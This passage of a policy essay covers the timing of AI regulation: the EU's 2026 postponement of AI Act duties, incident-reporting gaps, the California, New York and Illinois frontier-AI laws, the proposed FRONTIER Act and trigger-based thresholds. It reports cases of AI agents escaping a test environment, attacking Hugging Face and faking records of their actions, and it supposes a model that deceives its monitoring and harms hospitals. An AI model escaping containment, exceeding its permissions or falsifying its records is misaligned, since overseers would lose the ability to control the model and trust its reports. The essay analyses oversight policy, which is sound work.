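On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act. Parliament and the Council agreed on a final version in May 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

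The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed two sets of duties. Those for AI in listed high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, now start in December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Those for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, now start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

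The Omnibus also relaxed other requirements. Companies now only have to take measures to help their staff understand AI, not ensure that they do. Small and medium-sized firms get simpler paperwork. Providers whose image and text generators were already on the market got four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The Omnibus moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own safety law, a change that AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes to lobbying by the German chancellor.

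The core duties for general-purpose models did not change, nor did the date when the Commission could begin enforcing them. In some respects the Act became stricter. The AI Office gained sole authority over most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider of a general image generator breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and the safeguards against it are inadequate.

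Parliament backed that ban in March 2026, and it took effect on December 2, eight or nine months later. The harm was already visible, few politicians wanted to defend the products, and a suitable bill was already moving through the legislature. Even with these advantages, the EU would have been too slow for a danger that came with six months' warning.

The EU postponed part of the Act mainly because it had not finished its own preparations. The technical standards for high-risk AI were late, as were many national authorities and inspection arrangements. Such standards tell a company in detail how to meet a legal requirement, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. According to the regulation, these delays made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. The regulation also cites competitiveness, mainly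 to support companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product-safety laws.

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, written during the negotiations over the delay, reports that European data protection authorities warned of a regulatory backslide and that civil society groups thought the changes would weaken fundamental rights. A person rejected by a biased hiring program in early 2027 will not have the protection that was due to be in place by then under the 2024 law.

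The European Commission replied that its consultations in 2025 had revealed practical problems that it needed to fix for the Act to work at all. According to the regulation's preamble, the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That is broadly true of the high-risk rules once they apply, but people go without those rules for another sixteen months. Other EU law on discrimination and personal data still applies during that time, but it does not require the same testing and documentation in advance.

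Some effects of the delay will also outlast it. The high-risk duties cover a system sold before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that puts a hiring program on the market in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged after the duties begin. Under the original timetable, this exemption would have covered only systems sold before August 2026. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

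The Commission's practical argument is still fair. Under the old deadline, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and in some countries they would have had nobody to ask. But the EU had set that deadline itself and then did not finish its own part of the work on time. Companies that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little, and others may now expect the next deadline to move too. Parliament tried to limit that uncertainty by insisting on fixed dates.

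### The postponed duties and sudden danger

Critics of the Omnibus can reasonably say that the EU set its high-risk rules too early and then had to postpone them, because the rules' start date came before the standards they depended on. The postponement provides little evidence about rules for sudden dangers, because most of the postponed duties concern harms that develop slowly. If hiring programs discriminate, researchers can compare their decisions over months or years, and courts can award compensation. The delay hurts the people affected, but regulators can still act later.

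Critical infrastructure is the main exception. An AI system that helps run a power grid or water supply could fail within minutes, and the EU has also postponed the duties for such systems. However, such a failure would not require a frontier model.

The duties for frontier models started on time, even though negotiators added them late. Two differences probably helped. Developers can rely on the Code of Practice until the EU publishes a formal standard, so the late standards did not delay these duties. The Commission also enforces them alone, while most high-risk rules depend on authorities in all 27 member countries. Lawmakers who want a rule to start quickly could offer a temporary way to comply and assign enforcement to a single existing regulator.

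Through the Omnibus, the EU postponed and loosened parts of a major law less than two years old, 250 days after the Commission proposed the changes. This bears on the argument for waiting made by Rinehart and others, which assumes that early rules are hard to undo. The change was probably easier because the postponed duties had not started, so no agency or industry had yet come to depend on them. A late start date can therefore preserve some option value, since lawmakers can pass a rule early and still revise it before anyone has to comply. But opponents can also use that time to weaken the rule.

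### Would incident reporting catch a fast-moving danger?

The duty to report serious incidents matters most for a sudden danger, because the company may be the only one that knows about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that as of July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI. Developers of models with systemic risk must report to the AI Office "without undue delay", a less precise deadline than SB 1047's 72 hours.

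A case in July 2026 showed how uncertain the duty is. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 active agents joined the attack. Some agents also faked the records of what they had done. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office.

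The Act may not have required it to. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* traces the problem to the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

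The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems with particular uses and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to report such a breach if their model led to it, even indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI finds this reading convincing because reporting is meant to inform regulators about systemic risks. But neither document binds the courts, so a company that wants to report less can argue for the narrower definition.

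Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way, also took part. In the Institute's view, Sol's involvement is the more natural reason for a duty to report, and the report would then have to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty might not have applied. Some legal scholars argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but this reading would not cover a model that a company plans to keep for itself.

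This is the more serious gap for sudden dangers, because new abilities tend to appear first in unreleased models. A developer could use such a model for its own research and have no clear duty to tell the AI Office if something went wrong.

Companies also differ in what they choose to report, and a single company may be inconsistent. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

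The Act would therefore probably lead a developer to report an attack by its released model, provided that the developer had signed the Code and interpreted it broadly. A report is less likely if the model is unreleased, or if testers stop it in time. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they can only help prevent later incidents. Earlier warning has to come from the duties to notify the Commission and assess risks, which begin before release for models intended for the EU market.

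The AI Office could fix some of these gaps quickly, without a new law, by amending its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count and to include near misses that reveal a much greater risk. The Institute also wants to extend reporting to internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, but it is unsure whether the current Act allows this. If it does not, Parliament and the Council would have to approve the change.

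The Institute also suggests rewarding companies for reporting. Aviation has "safe harbor" rules that protect people from punishment if they report a problem. For AI, a full safe harbor could let a careless developer avoid a fine by confessing promptly. The Institute's milder version would have the AI Office presume good faith from companies that report all their incidents and focus on monitoring them. This would encourage reporting while leaving the Office free to fine seriously careless companies.

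## American transparency laws and the attempts to override them

After the veto of SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois each passed a milder law that makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but does not let the state block a model. Some members of Congress have tried to stop states from writing such transparency rules, at first without offering a national rule instead.

### Three laws and their dates

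California's legislature took up SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on January 7, 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on January 1, 2026, 359 days after its introduction.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audits |
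|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | From January 1, 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above a compute threshold. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. The EU's AI Act has no clear equivalent for a model that a company never intends to sell.

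New York started with a tougher bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The original act would have taken effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendment moved the date to January 1, 2027, adding more than nine months to the response time without any new drafting or debate about the danger.

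Illinois passed its law quickly but gave companies longer to comply with parts of it. On February 3, 2026, a state senator introduced Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which had the same title as the final act, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 five months later. But according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the duties to publish a safety plan and undergo audits do not begin until 2028, which is 23 months after the first bill was introduced.

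The audit requirement takes effect later because few firms know how to audit an AI developer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later date gives them about a year and a half to learn. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 for the same reason, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not require audits. Setting a date for mandatory audits probably helps create auditors, since firms have little reason to hire and train people for audits that nobody is required to buy.

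### The case for disclosure first

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the main developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore mostly requires other companies to do what the more open ones were already doing. A company can meet the duty to report on a new model with its system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks that many developers already publish.

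The reports should also help lawmakers write better rules later. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Another department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The legislators noted that models from smaller companies might also become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

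A disclosure rule makes good use of option value because it imposes little burden and leaves stricter rules available. It also fits Casper and colleagues' argument that weak evidence is a reason to require reports.

But learning this way is slow. Suppose a serious incident happened in February 2026. The first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, and a bill written in response, moving as fast as SB 53 did, would take effect in January 2028, almost two years after the incident. The state may forward an individual report to the legislature or the federal government at any time, so a serious case doesn't have to wait for the summary. Even then, a new law would take most of a year.

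The laws also give companies a reason to be vague. California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, so a company that promises specific tests by specific dates takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises to consider testing. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which should help a little. The maximum fine for a first violation is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and far less for the largest companies, so the law depends heavily on companies caring about their reputations.

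### A danger that unfolds in ten days

Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that one of its models has deceived the company's monitoring software and broken into outside computers. On day 10 the model shuts down several hospitals' systems, and patients die.

California and New York both require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. We assume the case qualifies on day 0.

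| Deadline | Latest date for the report | Time before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | Day 15 | None, since the report may come five days after the harm |
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Day 3 | Seven days |
| 24 hours (California and New York, if people could soon die or be seriously hurt) | Day 1 | Nine days |

California law lets a company investigate quietly for two weeks before reporting, although a responsible company would report sooner. If the company finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. This shorter deadline is the most useful part of the law for a sudden danger, but it depends on the company's judgment when it knows least. It does not apply to an attack that threatens only money or data, however large the loss.

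New York's three-day reporting period starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If its engineers take four days to reach that point, the report is due on day 7.

The agency that receives a report also needs people who can understand it. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them, but SB 53 does not require it to employ anyone who can judge an AI model. New York is setting up an office for this purpose in its Department of Financial Services and will charge large developers for it, so the office should at least have money to hire engineers. In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

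Suppose officials must act by day 10, and New York's office takes two days to understand the report and two more to reach someone who can act. If the report arrives on day 3, officials are ready on day 7, with three days left. If it arrives on day 7, they are ready on day 11, a day too late. A 72-hour deadline limits only part of the response time, and the staff who read the report matter about as much.

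Even officials who are ready on day 7 may not be able to do much. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets them order the developer to shut the model down. They can ask the developer to stop, pass the report to other government bodies and try to warn hospitals. The attorney general can sue later if the developer broke the law. A warning could still save lives, because a hospital can disconnect its systems or switch to paper records in a day or two.

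New York's legislators seem to have noticed this limit. They copied much of California's explanation of why reporting is necessary, but shortened the claim that reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to "monitor effectively", which describes both laws more accurately.

The result is worse if the danger begins with a theft. Suppose the developer discovers on day 0 that thieves have copied the model, and the thieves use it to attack the hospitals on day 10. In both states, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, becomes a reportable incident only once it causes death or injury. The developer would have to report it to New York by day 13 and to California by day 25. The 24-hour rule would not help before the attack either, because it applies only once there is an incident.

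California could easily fix some of this by adopting New York's deadline and counting a theft as an incident even if no one has been harmed yet. Companies would have to send a few more reports, and officials would have time to use them.

### The attempts to stop state rules

In May 2025, before any of these laws passed, the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove this moratorium. In December the White House issued an executive order that threatened states with federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding over their AI laws. IAPP describes the RAISE Act as the first major state AI law to pass despite that order.

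In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower measure, the draft Great American AI Act, which would preempt state rules for three years. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls the draft the most serious bipartisan attempt yet at a comprehensive AI law.

Supporters of preemption want one national rule. They argue that developers generally release the same model in every state, and that meeting fifty different sets of requirements would take up staff time that could go into safety work. They also argue that Congress needs time to learn about AI before it commits the country to a policy, and that a few large states should not decide for everyone. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American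 AI market.

The complaint about a patchwork is weaker for these three laws than for AI law in general. They are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. A company can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting everywhere within 72 hours, or 24 when lives are in danger. California and New York also let companies follow an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's. But supporters of preemption can fairly point out that SB 53 itself stops California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on the same subject, for much the same reason.

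The argument about learning is even weaker, because if states could not require incident reports, Congress would have fewer incidents to learn from. It also could not compare the states' approaches, for example to see whether reports written within 72 hours contain enough to be useful.

Opponents of an override mainly object that Congress may block state laws and then pass nothing. The record supports them so far. In the 17 months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, three states passed frontier AI laws and Congress passed none. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The moratorium would have made states wait until 2035.

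For a sudden danger, it also helps to have more than one legislature able to respond. Suppose Congress has a 30% chance of passing a useful rule in time and the states have a 50% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65%*

With the states barred, it is 30%. These numbers are invented, and the true gain would be smaller because the same evidence would influence both. Preemption also seems more likely to slow Congress down than to speed it up, because companies that dislike differing state laws have a strong reason to support a federal law, and a moratorium would remove that reason. Congress could still act faster if it felt solely responsible.

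A three-year preemption is much less risky than a ten-year one because it expires sooner if Congress cannot agree on what to do next. Three years is still a long time in AI, given how much models improved at hacking between 2023 and 2025. Whether a three-year preemption is acceptable depends mainly on whether a federal rule is in force during that time.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would provide such a rule. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill goes beyond a transparency law because it would let the federal government stop a model in an emergency.

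The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones. The dollar amounts cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model above a compute threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people could soon die or be seriously hurt |
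| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; have a yearly outside audit; register with the government; report on internal risks, normally every three months |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

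The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan and the company's other precautions are good enough. The verifier's review helps because a company can easily comply with a vague plan. But the verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can reliably measure either. Each company would also choose and pay its own verifier, although the government could revoke the verifier's license for poor work.

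The bill would also fix the problem with thefts, because it counts any theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. In the theft example, the federal government would receive a report by day 3, a week before the attack. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's agents injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. SB 53 would cover such a case only if the agents' faked records amounted to deception that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, while the FRONTIER Act would require only a loss of control over the model.

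The most important power for a sudden danger is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. In the most urgent cases, the Secretary does not have to give notice first. The company can ask for a hearing, but until there is a final order, courts can intervene only on constitutional grounds. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

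In the example of the deceptive model, the Secretary could therefore order the company on day 3 or 4 to stop running it. Verifiers would also have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would not affect copies that thieves already had.

The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This sensibly limits abuse of a strong power, but it would also remove Dean Ball's fallback of seizing a laboratory's computers under the Defense Production Act. If the Secretary of Commerce were slow or unwilling to act, nobody else in the executive branch could use an older law for that purpose.

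The bill's weakest point is the order in which its parts begin. It would stop states from enforcing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A court might take "new" to spare laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. The preemption has no delayed start date and no expiry date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal duties would arrive more slowly:

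- Emergency orders, reports on new models and 24-hour reports to law enforcement could begin at once.
- The government would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving other incident reports.
- Safety plans, yearly audits and registration would start after a year.
- Verification would start up to a year after the government licensed the first suitable verifier, and it would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules.

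For up to six months, a developer might not have to report an incident to anyone unless people could soon die or be seriously hurt. California would have required a report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. For up to a year, there might be no law in the country requiring a safety plan. Congress could close these gaps by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. This would add almost nothing to companies' compliance costs, since they would already be following the state laws.

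Officials could also raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and the states could not fill the gap with their own reporting rules.

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to take effect soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the bill, was last updated in September and listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. Anthropic has since circulated its own bill. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so unless both houses pass the FRONTIER Act in the remaining weeks of December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

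## Rules written in advance that switch on at a threshold

The legislature is usually the slowest part of a response, so it might help if legislators finished their work before the danger appeared. They could pass a contingent law, whose duties begin only once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. The Penn State law professor Martin Skladany proposes such laws in *Adaptive AI Laws*, an essay for the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

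Skladany proposes several tools. A trigger brings in a rule at a fixed point, for example a ban on certain training data once AI models reach a chosen benchmark score. A sliding scale tightens a rule gradually, for example by letting fewer people use medical research models as they become more powerful. A decision tree sets different rules for different outcomes. For example, unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich would go up if AI destroys jobs, while workers would get better sick leave and companies would get fewer subsidies if it creates them.

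Legislators would then not have to predict how AI will develop, and companies would know in advance which rules would apply in each case. A contingent law may also be easier to pass because few of its duties begin at once. But the law could be worse as a result, since companies have less reason to study a bill and point out its mistakes if it may never affect them. Skladany leaves legislators and policy experts to choose the benchmarks, which is probably the hardest part.

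### The parts of the response time that remain

A contingent law takes drafting and passage out of the response time, and legislators can also remove the wait for a start date. In return, somebody has to establish that the condition holds:

*response time = confirming the trigger + staffing + enforcement*

In the earlier example, the warning comes in March and the harm in September. Suppose that under a contingent law an agency needs two months to confirm the trigger and three to hire inspectors. The rule is then working in August, a month before the harm. If a company disputes the test results in court for two months, that slips to October, a month too late. This is still much faster than a law that takes two years, but the speed depends on a trigger that nobody can dispute for long.

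Agencies can also do some of the remaining work early. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that California's governor plans an order to help agencies put new AI safety laws into effect faster by starting preparation before the laws pass.

A law can also let an official decide when the danger is great enough to act. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, much like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Such a power can deal with dangers that the drafters of a fixed trigger didn't foresee, but unlike a fixed trigger, it depends on an official who may hesitate or come under political pressure.

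*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off. Specific rules are easier to enforce but quickly go out of date, while broad principles adapt better but leave companies less certain of their duties. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as regulators learn. That advice is hard to apply to contingent laws, because legislators would have to choose a precise trigger when they know least about where to set it.

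### What to measure

Legislators could tie a rule to the computing power used in training, to an ability that shows up in tests, or to harm that has already happened.

| Trigger | When it fires | Likely false alarm | Likely miss | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | A huge but harmless model | A small or efficient model that is dangerous | Train just below the threshold |
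| Tested capability | After training, ideally before release | A high score on a test that predicts real use badly | An ability that testers fail to bring out | Test late or half-heartedly |
| Observed harm | After the damage | A harm with some other cause | A harm that nobody traces to AI | Keep quiet about incidents |

A rule triggered by actual harm rests on the best evidence, but it takes effect only after the warning interval is over. That is acceptable for slow harms such as job losses. For a sudden danger, a near miss would be a better trigger. The governor's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If a law had required tighter containment rules after the third such incident, those rules would already be in force.

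Capability triggers come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but good tests are slow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. Someone then has to decide how large a difference should trigger the rules.

Benchmarks are quicker, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that on MMLU, a test published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. A trigger set at 60% would have fired by 2023, on models that few people now consider dangerous, and one set at 95% would probably never fire.

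For recursive self-improvement, measuring the company may work better than measuring the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A rule triggered by the first measure could take effect while a model was still secret. But the numbers would come from the company, so outsiders would need a way to check them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who get access similar to an employee's.

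### Compute thresholds in current law

So far lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on compute, partly because a developer can calculate it before training from the number of chips and the length of the run. The definition quoted by the California Department of Technology covers a developer that has used "or intends to use" enough computing power, so some duties can begin before the model exists.

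The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and New York and 10^25 in the EU. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material change, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU also counts cumulative computation, and the preamble to its AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, such as text an older model writes to train a new one. California's definition does not mention synthetic data.

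On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. By that count, these models fall below California's threshold, which gives lawmakers a reason to recheck thresholds like this one.

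California's law may still cover Anthropic. A commenter on the same post points out that "most" does not rule out the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, which must have a safety plan. But the law would not require separate reports on models below the threshold, even if they were among the best in the world. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of Anthropic's models, though Kaplan adds that many used considerably less than 10^26.

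Outsiders had not noticed because public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high, according to Kaplan. Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable AI models in the main public database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. A regulator can't reliably apply a compute threshold unless developers have to disclose how much compute they used.

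### How a fixed threshold wears out

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If it continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take, a year from now,

*10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25*

and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. To keep covering equally capable models, California would have to lower its threshold to the EU's current level within about 15 months.

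Our World in Data's highest estimate of training compute is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading model released in September 2026. At the sixfold rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10^26 operations by about December 2027, and so could have one without meeting California's definition of a frontier developer. This assumes the sixfold rate applies to the largest models, which is uncertain.

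A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time. Our World in Data finds that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer that uses 10^25 operations today will pass 10^26 in about 19 months. The law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) worry about this problem in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. They expect thresholds meant for a few extreme cases to end up covering ordinary models.

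David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made the same complaint about the 10^25 threshold in the bill that Anthropic has been circulating. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later put the threshold at about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's statement four days later weakens this argument, because the gap is less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models. But Sacks is right that the number of companies above 10^25 will grow.

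Lowering the compute threshold every year would keep up with gains in efficiency but would bring in small companies sooner. A revenue test, like the $500 million one in California's law, can spare them the heavier duties. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that leaves out compute and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A company that finds a better algorithm would still be covered unless it also spent less. But spending is an even rougher guide to danger than compute, and a small group with an efficient method would fall below both thresholds.

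Who can change the threshold also matters. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The vetoed *SB 1047* would have given a California agency similar powers. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology may only advise the legislature, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. A new threshold would therefore probably not apply before January 2028, after another year of efficiency gains. Legislators could avoid this delay by writing a yearly reduction into the law and letting the department suspend it.

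### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a trained model's perplexity instead of the computing power used to train it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions still are. A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among five equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips, which is why a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it an improvement on compute alone.

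Pre-training perplexity has a large weakness: it does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code or solve science problems. Pachocki concedes this and adds that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Presumably such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so look weaker than it was. They think a perplexity limit would be good but that other ways of slowing development would be better.

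Kaplan sees drawbacks too, but published Anthropic's perplexity trend in response. A regulator could use perplexity alongside compute and capability tests, so that a company would have to get around all of them.

### The companies' own triggers

Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to pass certain limits until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their AI. This is a new version of an if-then commitment, a company's pledge to adopt a specific safeguard if a model turns out to have a specific ability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure customers can't easily get that help from it.

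The best-known set of such pledges is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It set out safety levels modeled on those of biology laboratories, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Anthropic pledged to pause if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities. The policy was meant partly as a template for policymakers, according to tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025). Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under this policy in May 2025.

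But companies also changed their policies as the thresholds came closer. About a week before it added those safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and public safety goals.

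OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability under the framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

Some of these changes may have been sensible, since a company that learns more about a risk should be able to correct a badly set threshold. But the same company set the threshold, tested the model and decided whether to revise the rule, all while rivals were catching up. Keeping a promise becomes harder under that pressure, just when the promise starts to matter. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario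 Amodei, called "very substantial".

Skladany considers if-then commitments insufficient because they don't apply to every developer, carry no penalties and leave a private company to decide what is safe enough. A law can fix all three problems. Much of Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause would also no longer apply under such a law, because domestic rivals, though not foreign ones, would have to stop at the same threshold.

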